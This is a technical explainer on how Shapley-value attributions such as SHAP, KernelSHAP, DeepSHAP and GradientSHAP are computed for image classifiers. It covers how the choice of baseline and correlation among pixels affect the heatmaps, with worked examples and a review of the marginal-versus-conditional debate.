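# How reliable are Shapley-value attributions for image classifiers? The effects of baseline choice and correlated features

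## How Shapley values are computed for an image

An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that takes the pixels of an image and returns a score for each class on a fixed list (egret, crane, flamingo and so on). An attribution method explains one of those scores by giving each part of the image a number, called its attribution, for its contribution to the score. These numbers are usually shown as a heatmap over the image. Shapley-value methods base them on a rule from cooperative game theory, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing a joint payoff among the players who earned it. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced the best-known of these methods, SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which is also the name of the open-source library that calculates such attributions.

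Anyone who relies on such a heatmap needs to know how much of it comes from the classifier and how much from the method of calculation. For Shapley values, the main doubt is about what replaces the missing parts of an image. The calculation uses the classifier's output for images with parts missing, but a classifier only gives outputs for complete images, so whoever computes the values has to choose a replacement.

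### The formula and its axioms

The units that receive credit are the players. In an image they may be single pixels, square patches, or superpixels, which are connected groups of similar neighbouring pixels. Let $N$ be the set of all $d$ players. A coalition $S$ is a set of players treated as present while the rest of the image counts as missing, and the value function $v(S)$ gives the model's output when only $S$ is present. The Shapley value of player $i$ is

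$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

The bracketed term is the change in the output when $i$ joins the coalition $S$. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, explain the fraction in front by counting the orders in which the players can arrive one at a time. There are $d!$ possible orders, and in $|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!$ of them the members of $S$ come first, then $i$, then everyone else. If all orders are equally likely, the fraction is the probability that the players who arrive before $i$ are exactly those in $S$, and the Shapley value is the average contribution of $i$ over all orders.

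In a random order, a player is equally likely to occupy any position, so about half of the comparisons that make up its score involve images with more than half of their content missing.

Four axioms single out this formula:

- Efficiency: the attributions add up to $v(N) - v(\varnothing)$, the output for the whole image minus the output with everything missing.
- Symmetry: two players that make the same difference to every coalition receive the same attribution.
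- Linearity: if a value function is a weighted sum of two others, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs.
- Null player: a player that never changes the output receives zero.

The proof that no other rule satisfies all four is short enough to sketch. Take the simplest possible game, in which the payoff is 1 if every member of some group $T$ is present and 0 otherwise. Players outside $T$ get nothing, by the null-player axiom. Those inside split the 1 equally, by symmetry and efficiency. Every value function with $v(\varnothing)=0$ is a weighted sum of such games, so linearity settles the rest. (A non-zero $v(\varnothing)$ is only a constant, and subtracting it first changes no attribution.)

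Lundberg and Lee derive the same formula from three properties of their own, and they state that the solution is unique for a given way of turning "present" and "missing" into an actual input. The axioms apply only after someone chooses $v$, and they do not favour one $v$ over another.

### What stands in for missing pixels

A network built for photographs of 224 by 224 pixels needs a colour at every pixel and has no special value for a missing one. Black doesn't mark a pixel as missing, because a black square in a photograph could be a window at night.

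One way around this is to train a separate model for every coalition, each on data that lacks the other features. Shapley regression values, an older method for linear models, do this. For a deep network and an image of only 20 patches, it would take about a million training runs, and the scores would depend on all of those networks, not only the one being explained. Practitioners therefore keep the single trained network $f$ and substitute something for the missing pixels. Here $x_S$ denotes the pixels of the image $x$ that belong to the coalition, and $\bar S$ denotes all the others. There are three families of value function.

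The simplest uses a baseline, one fixed image $b$ (black, white, the mean colour, a blurred copy of the picture, noise), and copies the missing pixels from it:

$$v(S) = f(x_S,\, b_{\bar S}).$$

A background distribution replaces the single image with a set of images $D$, often a sample of the training data. The calculation fills the gap from each of them in turn and averages the outputs:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}_{b \sim D}\bigl[f(x_S,\, b_{\bar S})\bigr].$$

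Replacement pixels are drawn without regard to the pixels that are kept, so the resulting image may combine a dog's head with the lower half of a lorry. The resulting attributions are marginal Shapley values, which some authors call interventional or off-manifold.

A conditional distribution does take account of it:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr].$$

Here the average is over realistic images that agree with the picture on every pixel in $S$, so the dog's head is paired with a range of plausible dog bodies. The resulting values are called conditional, or on-manifold, Shapley values. They are hard to compute because no dataset contains many photographs that match exactly on one half and differ on the other, so a second model has to estimate what the missing half might have been.

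Lundberg and Lee connect all three in one short derivation. They define SHAP values with the conditional expectation, then assume that the features are independent, which turns the conditional distribution into the background distribution. If the model is also linear, averaging its outputs over the background images gives the same result as running it on their average, so a single mean image is enough. Lundberg and Lee treat both assumptions as optional simplifications. Neither holds for photographs and deep networks, because neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated and deep networks are highly nonlinear. What most software computes for an image therefore differs considerably from the quantity in the definition.

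Both weaknesses that concern users of these heatmaps stem from these formulas. Under the first two, the attributions depend on $b$ or $D$, so a different baseline can produce a different heatmap from the same classifier and picture. Correlation matters to the choice between the marginal and conditional formulas, which, as Sarpong and Commey note, yield the same Shapley values when the features are mutually independent and different values otherwise. A later section covers the dispute over which of the two is right.

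### Two patches and a black baseline

A toy case, which Sarpong and Commey also use, shows the whole calculation. An image has two patches, each of brightness 1. The classifier outputs the product of the two brightnesses, $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$, so it responds only when both patches are lit. The baseline is black, that is, 0. There are four coalitions:

| Patches present | Input to the classifier | Output |
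| --- | --- | --- |
| none | (0, 0) | 0 |
| patch 1 | (1, 0) | 0 |
| patch 2 | (0, 1) | 0 |
| both | (1, 1) | 1 |

If patch 1 arrives first it adds 0, and patch 2 then adds 1. In the opposite order patch 2 adds 0 and patch 1 adds 1. Each order has probability 1/2, so

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12\,(0-0) + \tfrac12\,(1-0) = \tfrac12,$$

and $\phi_2$ is the same by symmetry. The two add up to 1, the difference between the output for the full image and for the black one.

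Only the last row of the table is the image being explained. Masking produced the other three inputs, and the equal split depends on them as much as on the original image. A different baseline gives a different split, as the next section shows.

### Why exact values are out of reach

With two patches there are four coalitions, and with $d$ players there are $2^d$. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit for exact calculation at around 20 players. Images in MNIST, a standard test set of greyscale digits, have 28 by 28 pixels, so treating each pixel as a player gives about $10^{236}$ coalitions. The number of orders in which the pixels can arrive is even larger, about $3.2 \times 10^{1930}$ according to *Monte Carlo Multi-Feature Baseline Shapley (MMBS)* (Schut, van Liere and van Leeuwen, 2026).

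Shapley values are usually estimated by sampling. The algorithm draws random orders of the players, starts from the baseline, switches the players on one by one in each order, and averages the change in the model's output as each player is switched on. The estimate is unbiased, and its variance is inversely proportional to the number of orders, so halving the typical error takes four times as many orders.

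Sampling orders is still slow when every pixel is a player. Schut and colleagues timed it on ResNet50, a common network for ImageNet, the standard collection of photographs in a thousand classes. They treated each colour channel of each pixel as a player, which gives about 150,000 players and as many runs of the network per order. One order took 696 seconds on their graphics card. For the small clothing images of Fashion MNIST, they used 10,000 orders as a reference, at which point two independent estimates nearly matched. At the ResNet50 speed, 10,000 orders for one ImageNet photograph would take about eighty days. Practical tools therefore use fewer and larger players, or gradients in place of repeated masking.

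### The image tools

KernelSHAP takes the first shortcut. It is the general-purpose method of Lundberg and Lee and works with any model, since it needs nothing but outputs. It fits a linear formula, $\phi_0 + \sum_i \phi_i z_i$, to the outputs for many masked images, where $z_i$ is 1 if player $i$ is present and 0 if not. The fit weights each coalition by

$$\pi(S) = \frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|S|}\,|S|\,(d-|S|)},$$

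and with these weights, over all coalitions, the fitted coefficients are exactly the Shapley values. The weights are lopsided. For 16 patches, a coalition of one patch weighs 1/16 and a coalition of eight about 0.00002. For the empty and the full coalition the weight is infinite, which in practice means that the fit must match those two outputs exactly.

For images, KernelSHAP usually treats superpixels as the features. This idea comes from LIME, an earlier method that replaces a switched-off superpixel with an average of neighbouring pixels. In the SHAP library, a missing feature takes the values it has in a background dataset, which the user must supply. With superpixels, the features are on/off switches and a background of zeros means that all of them are off, so the replacement pixels are determined by the code the user writes to fill in the switched-off regions.

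The default number of model evaluations is 2,048 plus twice the number of features. For 50 superpixels, that is 2,148 evaluations, compared with about $10^{15}$ possible coalitions. Since version 0.47.0, the fit also selects only the top ten features by default, so 40 of the 50 superpixels get an attribution of zero whether or not the classifier responds to them.

DeepSHAP builds on DeepLIFT, which compares the network's activations for the picture with those for a reference image and passes the difference in output backwards, layer by layer, dividing each unit's share among its inputs. Lundberg and Lee derived the division rules from the Shapley values of the network's simple parts (linear layers, max-pooling units and activations with one input) and chained them together. This method is fast, but it only approximates the Shapley values of the whole network.

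The 2017 version used one reference, the average of the background images. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (Chen, Lundberg and Lee, 2021) argues that this is wrong for non-linear models, because the output for an average image is not the average of the outputs. It instead computes a set of attributions for each background image and averages them. If the Shapley values are exact, this average equals the marginal version, by linearity. The current SHAP explainer for deep networks also averages over many background samples, and its attributions approximately add up to the output for the picture minus the average output over the background.

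GradientSHAP needs a related method first. Integrated Gradients moves in a straight line from a baseline $b$ to the image $x$, brightening all pixels together, and sums the gradient along the way:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - b_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigl(b + \alpha(x-b)\bigr)\,d\alpha.$$

Integrated Gradients attributions also add up to $f(x) - f(b)$, and in the two-patch example they are also 1/2 for each patch. If the classifier is $x_1^2 x_2$ instead, the four outputs in the table don't change, so the Shapley values are still 1/2 each, but Integrated Gradients gives 2/3 to patch 1 and 1/3 to patch 2. The results differ because Shapley values depend only on images in which each patch is fully masked or unmasked, while Integrated Gradients depends on the partially masked images in between. Schut and colleagues combined the two methods by switching pixels on in random blocks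 and applying Integrated Gradients within each block. Their method equals the Shapley value for a fixed baseline when each block is one pixel, and Integrated Gradients when there is a single block. With eight blocks, it took 0.23 seconds per order on ResNet50.

Expected gradients, which is what GradientSHAP computes, averages Integrated Gradients over a background set:

$$\phi_i = \mathbb{E}_{b \sim D,\ \alpha \sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i - b_i)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigl(b + \alpha(x-b)\bigr)\right].$$

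Each sample uses one random background image and one random point on the line between it and the picture. The SHAP version draws 200 samples by default, in batches of 50, and adds no noise. The user must again supply the background. Captum's *GradientShap*, the PyTorch equivalent, adds white noise to the input and, according to its documentation, assumes that the input features are independent.

The Partition explainer returns to masking, with rectangles as players. It cuts the image repeatedly along horizontal and vertical lines and divides the credit down the resulting tree. Strictly, these are Owen values, a relative of Shapley values for grouped players. According to SHAP's *Exact explainer* page, computation grows with the square of the number of features on a balanced tree, compared with $2^M$ for exact Shapley values of $M$ features.

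SHAP's image masker has no default way to hide a region. The user chooses fixed pixel values, a blur with a given kernel size, or one of two inpainting algorithms, `inpaint_telea` and `inpaint_ns`. A blurred copy is a baseline as defined above, because it stays the same for every coalition. Inpainting fills the hidden region using the pixels around it, so the fill changes with the coalition. This makes it closer to the conditional family, although it uses a single guess while the conditional definition averages over many possible fills.

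The worked example, SHAP's *Explain ResNet50 ImageNet classification using Partition explainer*, uses `inpaint_telea` and recommends 300 to 500 evaluations for sufficiently fine regions. Its code runs only 100, although the comment above it gives 500, so copying the code produces a coarser map than recommended. The example also prints the base values, which are the classifier's outputs when the whole image is masked. These outputs are far from neutral, since one of the thousand classes has a probability of about 0.20, compared with 0.001 if all classes were equally likely.

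### Deletion and insertion curves

Researchers often have no correct heatmap to compare with, and they fall back on tests that use the classifier itself. A deletion test ranks the pixels by attribution, replaces them from the highest downwards, and records the output after each step. If the ranking picked out the pixels on which the output depends, the curve should fall fast. The area under the curve sums this up. For $n$ pixels it is

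$$\frac{1}{n+1}\sum_{k=0}^{n} f\bigl(x^{(k)}\bigr),$$

where $x^{(k)}$ is the image with the $k$ top-ranked pixels replaced, and lower is better. An insertion test runs the other way: it starts from a fully masked image and restores the pixels in the same order, so that a fast rise and a large area count as good. Either test needs something to put in place of the pixels that are gone. Schut and colleagues accordingly distinguish the attribution baseline, which produces the heatmap, from the evaluation baseline, which grades it.

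## What theory says about the baseline

The effect of the attribution baseline is easiest to see in a linear classifier, which gives every pixel a fixed weight: $f(x) = c + \sum_i w_i x_i$. When pixel $i$ joins a coalition, its value changes from $b_i$ to $x_i$ and the output changes by $w_i(x_i - b_i)$, whichever other pixels are present. All the differences in the Shapley average are therefore equal, and

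$$\phi_i = w_i\,(x_i - b_i).$$

The first factor, the weight, comes from the classifier. The second is the difference between the image and the baseline, so the attribution is zero wherever the two match, however large the weight.

Suppose a linear penguin classifier has a weight of −5 on a pixel in the middle of the bird's back, so the penguin score rises as that pixel darkens. If the pixel is black in the photograph, its attribution on a brightness scale from 0 to 1 is 0 with a black baseline, 2.5 with a mid-grey one and 5 with a white one. The choice of baseline can also change how pixels rank. With a black baseline, a pixel of weight 3 and brightness 0.4 gets 1.2, which puts it ahead of a pixel of weight 1 and brightness 0.9, which gets 0.9. With a white baseline, they get −1.8 and −0.1, so the first ranks below the second.

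In deep networks, Shapley values also give zero attribution to any pixel that equals its baseline value. If $x_i = b_i$, switching pixel $i$ on leaves the input unchanged, so every difference in the Shapley formula is zero. Integrated Gradients gives zero too, because its formula contains the factor $x_i - b_i$. *An exploration of the influence of path choice in game-theoretic attribution algorithms* (Ward, Kamkar and Budzik, 2020) proves that when a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, $\sum_i f_i(x_i)$, the usual axioms permit only one attribution, $f_i(x_i) - f_i(b_i)$.

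*Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (Chen, Lundberg and Lee, 2019) tested an all-zero baseline on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Dark regions received low attributions, including regions that plainly belonged to the object.

### A new baseline, a new question

The efficiency axiom requires the attributions to add up to $f(x) - f(b)$. Changing the baseline usually changes this total and the comparison that the heatmap explains. If an egret photograph scores 0.90, a black image 0.01 and a blurred copy of the photograph 0.30, the attributions add up to 0.89 with the black baseline and 0.60 with the blurred one. The heatmap explains why the photograph scores higher than a black image in the first case, and why it scores higher than its blurred copy in the second. Because the blurred copy already has much the same colours and broad shapes as the photograph, fine detail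 has to account for most of the difference between their scores.

Outside image classification, there is often a good reason to prefer one baseline. Chen and colleagues (2021) explained a network's prediction of fifteen-year mortality for a 74-year-old man. His age and sex accounted for much of the prediction when he was compared with the general population. Compared with other older men, his sex no longer mattered, his age mattered less, and his physical activity mattered much more. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2020) make use of the fact that a feature matching the baseline gets no attribution. For a rejected loan applicant, they suggest a baseline that matches the applicant on everything the applicant can't change, such as age, so that the explanation covers only the rest.

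A photograph rarely has such a natural comparison. The usual aim is a neutral baseline, but Schut and colleagues point out that a classifier's probabilities add up to one, so no image can score zero for every class. This matters less with a thousand classes, since a baseline can score close to zero for nearly all of them. But the two-patch example shows that a baseline with a low score isn't necessarily neutral.

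### The two patches against other baselines

In that example the classifier outputs the product of two brightnesses, $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$, and both patches have brightness 1. Let the scale run from 0 (black) to 2 (white), which makes the patches mid-grey. The outputs under three baselines are:

| Patches present | Black baseline (0, 0) | White baseline (2, 2) | Mixed baseline (2, 0) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
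| none | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| patch 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| patch 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| both | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With the white baseline, patch 1 lowers the output from 4 to 2 if it arrives first and from 2 to 1 if it arrives second:

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12\,(2-4) + \tfrac12\,(1-2) = -1.5.$$

Patch 2 gets the same by symmetry, and the two add up to $1 - 4 = -3$. With the mixed baseline,

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12\,(0-0) + \tfrac12\,(1-2) = -0.5, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12\,(2-0) + \tfrac12\,(1-0) = 1.5.$$

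Under the black baseline both values were +0.5. The picture and the classifier are the same in all three cases, and at this picture the classifier's output rises if either patch becomes brighter. The negative values mean only that a grey patch gives a lower output than the white patch it replaces. Many heatmaps show negative attributions in blue, but a blue region is evidence against the class only relative to the baseline.

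The same steps with symbols instead of numbers give $\phi_1 = \tfrac12 (x_1 - b_1)(x_2 + b_2)$. The sign depends on the baseline for patch 1, and the size depends on the baselines for both patches. A region's attribution can therefore change when only the replacement for another region changes. For example, the replacement for patch 2 is black in both the first and third columns, but the patch's attribution rises from 0.5 to 1.5 when the replacement for patch 1 turns white.

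The black and mixed baselines both give an output of 0, so $f(x) - f(b)$ is 1 for both, but the attributions still differ. Schut and colleagues saw the same in a real network, with baselines that all scored very low for the class in question. Ward and colleagues show that Integrated Gradients and Shapley values give identical results for products of two features, so the attributions here would be the same with either method.

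### What averaging over a background set does

If no single baseline stands out, one option is to use many. The theorem of Chen and colleagues states exactly what this produces. For a background set $D$, the marginal Shapley value is the average of the values for each baseline in the set:

$$\phi_i(D) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{b \in D} \phi_i(b).$$

This follows from linearity, because the value function for the set is the average of the value functions for the single baselines.

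Chen and colleagues start their proof from the conditional expectation in the original definition of SHAP, then switch to the marginal expectation. The theorem therefore covers only marginal values, although they wrote "true SHAP values" in the 2019 version. They state the restriction in the 2021 version.

It follows that a background set is no more neutral than the images in it. Take a set of two images, (2, 0) and (0, 2). Patch 1 gets −0.5 against the first and +1.5 against the second, patch 2 gets the reverse, and both averages are +0.5. This is exactly the result for a black baseline, under which neither patch ever had a negative value. Cancellation can also be complete. With three black images and one white, each patch gets

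$$\tfrac14\,(0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 - 1.5) = 0,$$

although the output depends on both patches. A blank region in an averaged heatmap can therefore mean that the region never mattered, or that it mattered in opposite directions against different backgrounds. The spread of the separate values would distinguish the two cases, and a tool that computes them one baseline at a time could report it at little extra cost.

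Chen and colleagues recommend background sets to correct the bias against dark pixels, and in their CIFAR-10 examples, using 1,000 random training images as the background restored attribution to dark regions. For a linear classifier, though, the averaged attribution is $w_i(x_i - \bar b_i)$, where $\bar b_i$ is the background mean at that pixel. A pixel that matches this mean therefore gets zero attribution, as a black pixel does with a black baseline. In a deep network such a pixel can get a nonzero attribution, because the values computed against each background image need not cancel when averaged. But the theorem does not rule out a bias against pixels of average colour.

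### Why the axioms leave the baseline open

Users often justify Shapley values by citing the proof that they are unique. Sundararajan and Najmi argue that this justification fails for machine-learning models because researchers have turned models into games in several ways, each with its own unique Shapley value, and the results differ widely.

Part of the trouble is that a player in Shapley's setting is either present or absent, while a pixel has a range of values. Once features are continuous, infinitely many methods satisfy the four axioms. Sundararajan and Najmi illustrate this with $f = (x_1 + x_2)^3$, the input (5, 1) and the baseline (0, 0). The output is 125 with only the first feature present, 1 with only the second and 216 with both. The Shapley values are

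$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12(125 - 0) + \tfrac12(216 - 1) = 170, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12(1 - 0) + \tfrac12(216 - 125) = 46.$$

Integrated Gradients divides the same 216 into 180 and 36.

Further axioms can distinguish the two methods. Both satisfy affine scale invariance, which requires that a change of units, such as Celsius to Fahrenheit, not change the attributions. Demand monotonicity requires that if the output never falls as a feature rises, raising that feature never lowers its attribution. Adding this axiom leaves only what Sundararajan and Najmi call Baseline Shapley, the Shapley value with one fixed baseline. Adding proportionality instead leaves only Integrated Gradients. When the model depends only on the sum of its features and the baseline is zero, proportionality requires attributions to be proportional to the feature values, which explains the 5 to 1 ratio between 180 and 36.

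These results don't determine which baseline to use. In both theorems, the attribution is a function of the input, the baseline and the model, and each axiom constrains it for a given baseline. Symmetry, for example, requires equal credit for two features only if they have the same value in the input and the same value in the baseline. Affine scale invariance involves a change to the baseline, but the input and the model change to match. No axiom relates the attributions from a black baseline to those from a white one, so both baselines can satisfy all the axioms. Sundararajan and Najmi accept this and regard the baseline as useful flexibility that puts an extra burden on the user. Where no choice is compelling, they suggest averaging over random baselines.

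Schut and colleagues (July 2026) show how little even a long list of axioms settles. They prove that Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients share eight. Besides efficiency, linearity, symmetry, the null-player axiom and affine scale invariance, the list includes:

- Implementation invariance: two networks that compute the same function get the same attributions.
- Sensitivity: if the picture and the baseline differ in one feature only and their outputs differ, that feature gets a non-zero attribution.
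- Non-decreasing positivity: if the output never falls on the way from the baseline to the picture, no attribution is negative.

The paper's block-wise method, which has Integrated Gradients and Baseline Shapley as its extreme cases, satisfies all eight properties for every block size, so fixing the baseline still leaves a family of possible methods. Their results differ in practice. On photographs, Integrated Gradients often places strong positive and negative values side by side within nearly uniform regions, and its maps can differ considerably from those of Baseline Shapley.

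Schut and colleagues also question whether the uniqueness theorem for Baseline Shapley applies to neural networks, because it comes from cost-sharing theory, which assumes that functions are smooth and never decrease. Sundararajan and Najmi handle decreasing functions by writing the model as the difference of two increasing ones. The smoothness objection is harder to dismiss, because many networks are piecewise linear and not smooth where the pieces meet.

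### What complete and linear methods cannot guarantee

A reasonable baseline does not guarantee that attributions reveal even how the classifier behaves near the picture. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) prove this in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* for every method that is linear and complete (their word for the efficiency axiom), including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. For moderately rich model classes, such as neural networks, inferences about the model's behaviour from these attributions can be no better than random guesses.

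A positive attribution doesn't show whether brightening a pixel will raise or lower the classifier's output. Suppose an image has a single pixel, with brightness 1 in the picture and 0 in the baseline, and consider two classifiers. The first outputs the brightness $x$. The second outputs $3x$ up to $x = 0.5$ and $2 - x$ above that. Both output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the picture, so by completeness the pixel's attribution is 1 in both cases. But making the pixel slightly brighter raises the first output and lowers the second. An attribution of zero doesn't show that the pixel is irrelevant either. If the output rises from 0 and then falls steeply back to 0 at $x = 1$, the attribution is zero even though a small change in brightness would change the output.

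The same argument applies to full images. Adding a function of pixel $i$ alone to any network leaves every Shapley value unchanged if the function has equal values at $b_i$ and $x_i$. This follows from linearity, efficiency and the null-player axiom. However, the addition can change the network's response to small changes in the image by any amount. The same is true when the features are patches, because their Shapley values depend only on images in which each patch is either shown whole or replaced entirely by the baseline. Linear classifiers avoid the problem because their slope is the same everywhere, so $\phi_i/(x_i - b_i)$ equals the pixel's weight whenever $x_i \neq b_i$.

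The theorem in the preprint *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) applies to complete and linear methods, and its proof for SHAP covers only the marginal version. Sarpong and Commey summarise it more broadly, as a proof that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once. The theorem is a worst-case result. Inferring a network's behaviour from its attributions fails for some networks in the class, but it may work better for a particular trained classifier. The preprint's tests on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 use individual pixels of small images, so they don't measure how well patches or superpixels work on large photographs.

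Bilodeau and colleagues consider tasks such as finding spurious features (does the classifier rely on the water behind the egret?) and recourse (what change to the input would alter the output?). They advise users to define such a task first and then run the model repeatedly on inputs altered to suit it, which can outperform more complex attribution methods.

Schut and colleagues reply that the axioms limit a method on some tasks but not all, and they cite their own method's strong results on the deletion test. The reply is fair, but that test relies on masking with a baseline, the same operation that defines Baseline Shapley. Strong results on it are therefore weak evidence about the water in the egret image or about small changes to the image.

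## What theory says about correlated features

Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are correlated, so the visible pixels carry information about the hidden ones. Conditional Shapley values use this information but marginal ones don't, so the two can differ even for an image with only two pixels.

### Credit for an unused pixel

Suppose a classifier outputs the brightness of one pixel and ignores another, so $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$. Both brightnesses are in standard deviations from their average, and they follow standard normal distributions with correlation $\rho$. If only pixel 2 is visible, the expected brightness of pixel 1 is $\rho x_2$. The two value functions differ only in that row:

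| Pixels present | Marginal $v(S)$ | Conditional $v(S)$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| none | 0 | 0 |
| pixel 1 | $x_1$ | $x_1$ |
| pixel 2 | 0 | $\rho x_2$ |
| both | $x_1$ | $x_1$ |

The marginal values are $x_1$ and 0. The conditional values are

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12\,(x_1 - 0) + \tfrac12\,(x_1 - \rho x_2) = x_1 - \tfrac{\rho x_2}{2}, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12\,(\rho x_2 - 0) + \tfrac12\,(x_1 - x_1) = \tfrac{\rho x_2}{2}.$$

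With $\rho = 0.9$ and both pixels one standard deviation brighter than average, this gives 0.55 for pixel 1 and 0.45 for pixel 2. Pixel 2 gets nearly half the credit although the classifier never uses it. Pixel 2 contributes nothing when it is added after pixel 1, so all of its credit comes from the order in which it is added first, when its brightness is evidence about pixel 1.

A fixed baseline $b$ gives $x_1 - b_1$ and 0, so on this point black and blurred baselines behave like the marginal version.

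Conditional Shapley values can also be large when the model's output equals its average. If pixel 1 is exactly average and pixel 2 is one standard deviation brighter than average, the output is 0, its average value, but the attributions are −0.45 for pixel 1 and +0.45 for pixel 2.

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) derives both versions for linear models with normally distributed features. The marginal value is again the weight times the distance from the mean. For the conditional value, each missing feature takes its expected value given the features that are present, which requires the mean and covariance of the data. The paper's simulated example has $f = x_1 + 2x_2 + 3x_3$ and the input (1, 1, 1). With independent features, the attributions are 1, 2 and 3. If features 2 and 3 have correlation $\rho$, their conditional values are $2 + \rho/2$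 and $3 - \rho/2$, which both approach 2.5 as $\rho$ approaches 1. The sampled estimates took longer to converge under strong correlation, because the order in which features are added then affects the result.

### Pixels that are always equal

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, take the limiting case of two pixels that are always equal: both 1 in half of all images and both 0 in the other half. The classifier is again $f = x_1$. A second classifier, $g = x_2$, gives the same output as $f$ on every real image. When both pixels are 1, the output is 1 and the average output is 1/2, which leaves 1/2 to divide:

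| Classifier | Marginal (pixel 1, pixel 2) | Conditional (pixel 1, pixel 2) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $f = x_1$ | 1/2, 0 | 1/4, 1/4 |
| $g = x_2$ | 0, 1/2 | 1/4, 1/4 |

The marginal values assign all the credit to a different pixel for each of the two classifiers, while the conditional values are the same for both. Similarly, if a patch of egret and a patch of water always appear together in the training photographs, a classifier that responds only to the bird and one that responds only to the water get the same conditional heatmap.

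When $k$ pixels are identical, the first one added reveals the rest, and each is equally likely to be first. Conditional Shapley values therefore give each pixel $1/k$ of the group's credit, whether the classifier uses all of them or just one. This makes large uniform regions look faint. Suppose a sky of 10,000 nearly identical pixels receives 0.5 in total, and a one-pixel glint on the water receives 0.01. Each sky pixel gets about 0.00005, so it appears 200 times fainter than the glint on the heatmap, even though the sky as a whole contributes 50 times as much. The attribution is also even across the sky, so it doesn't show which part the classifier uses.

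The region's total depends on its size as well. Let region $A$ consist of $a$ identical pixels and region $B$ of $b$ identical pixels, with the two regions independent of each other. The first pixel to arrive belongs to $A$ with probability $a/(a+b)$, so the conditional total for $A$ is

$$\frac{a}{a+b}\,\bigl[v(A) - v(\varnothing)\bigr] + \frac{b}{a+b}\,\bigl[v(A \cup B) - v(B)\bigr].$$

This generalises a case in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020), where one feature has a single exact copy. Suppose the classifier outputs 1 only if both regions are lit, and each is lit in half of all images. For an image with both lit, $v$ is 1/4 with nothing visible, 1/2 with either region visible and 1 with both. Regions of equal size get attributions of 0.375 each. If $A$ is one pixel and $B$ is ninety-nine,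 $A$ gets 0.4975 and the whole of $B$ gets 0.2525, although the classifier's output depends on both regions in the same way.

A pixel in a photograph can often be predicted from its neighbours, even though neighbouring pixels are seldom identical. Such a pixel gains credit mainly when few other pixels are visible, because it adds little information once a neighbour has been revealed. Suppose any one of its eight neighbours is enough to predict it. When a fraction $t$ of a large image is visible, the chance that all eight neighbours are still hidden is about $(1-t)^8$, which is 43% with a tenth of the image visible and 0.4% with half visible. Across all orders in which pixels can be revealed, the pixel comes before all eight neighbours one time in nine, and in about 92% of those cases less than a quarter of the image is visible. Its conditional attribution therefore depends mostly on what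 a few scattered pixels imply about the whole photograph, when the missing content is hardest to infer.

### The case for marginal values

Janzing and colleagues argue from causality. They distinguish the true features of an object from the numbers that someone feeds into the algorithm. In the world, a change to one feature may go together with changes in others, because they share a cause. In the computer, anyone can change one input and leave the others alone, and the output depends on nothing but the inputs. To find the effect of setting the inputs in $S$ to $x_S$, one should therefore let the remaining inputs vary as they usually do:

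$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[Y \mid do(X_S = x_S)\bigr] = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\bigr].$$

Here $Y$ is the algorithm's output, and the *do* notation, from Judea Pearl's theory of causality, marks values that someone sets rather than observes. The right-hand side is the marginal value function. This argument doesn't require knowing how the features influence one another in the world.

Janzing and colleagues consider the marginal expectation correct, and they warn against "improving" SHAP with better estimates of the conditional expectation. If they are right, the SHAP software computes a better quantity than the one in SHAP's definition.

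They also report experiments with linear models, on simulated normal data and on measurements from smartphone sensors. They take the correct attribution to be each feature's weight times its distance from the mean, and marginal values come closer to this than conditional values do. But for a linear model, the same formula defines the marginal values, so the experiments show that conditional and marginal values differ, not which are right.

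Sundararajan and Najmi object to conditional values because they break an axiom called Dummy, which requires zero attribution for any feature that the model doesn't use. Shapley's null-player axiom is similar, but it applies to the value function $v$ rather than the model $f$. In the opening example, pixel 2 has no effect on $f$, but it changes the conditional $v$ because it helps predict pixel 1. Conditional values can therefore satisfy all of Shapley's axioms and still be nonzero for an unused feature. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model to predict the progress of diabetes from data on 442 patients. The model used three of the ten available features, but the other seven also had nonzero conditional values. Someone checking the model for unfairness might wrongly conclude that it used a feature its developers had left out.

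The sign of a conditional value can also mislead. In another of their examples, the model is $f = 100x_1 + x_2$, and there are three equally likely inputs: (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1). Raising $x_2$ from 0 to 1 always raises the output by 1, but the conditional value of feature 2 is about −7.9 for the input (1, 1) and about +16.1 for (1, 0). This happens because $x_2 = 0$ occurs only together with $x_1 = 1$, which adds 100 to the output. If the features were pixels, a dark pixel could get a large positive value even though brightening it would slightly raise the classifier's output.

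### The case for conditional values

The main objection to marginal values is that they depend on inputs that could not occur. When features are highly dependent, the marginal calculation runs the model on combinations of feature values unlike anything in its training data. In *shapr*, Jullum, Olsen and colleagues (2025) argue that the model's outputs for these combinations have little practical relevance and can lead to misleading conclusions. They credit Aas, Jullum and Løland (2021) with identifying this problem and developing the first proper methods for estimating conditional values. They also find that nearly all available software, including SHAP and Captum, still computes only marginal values.

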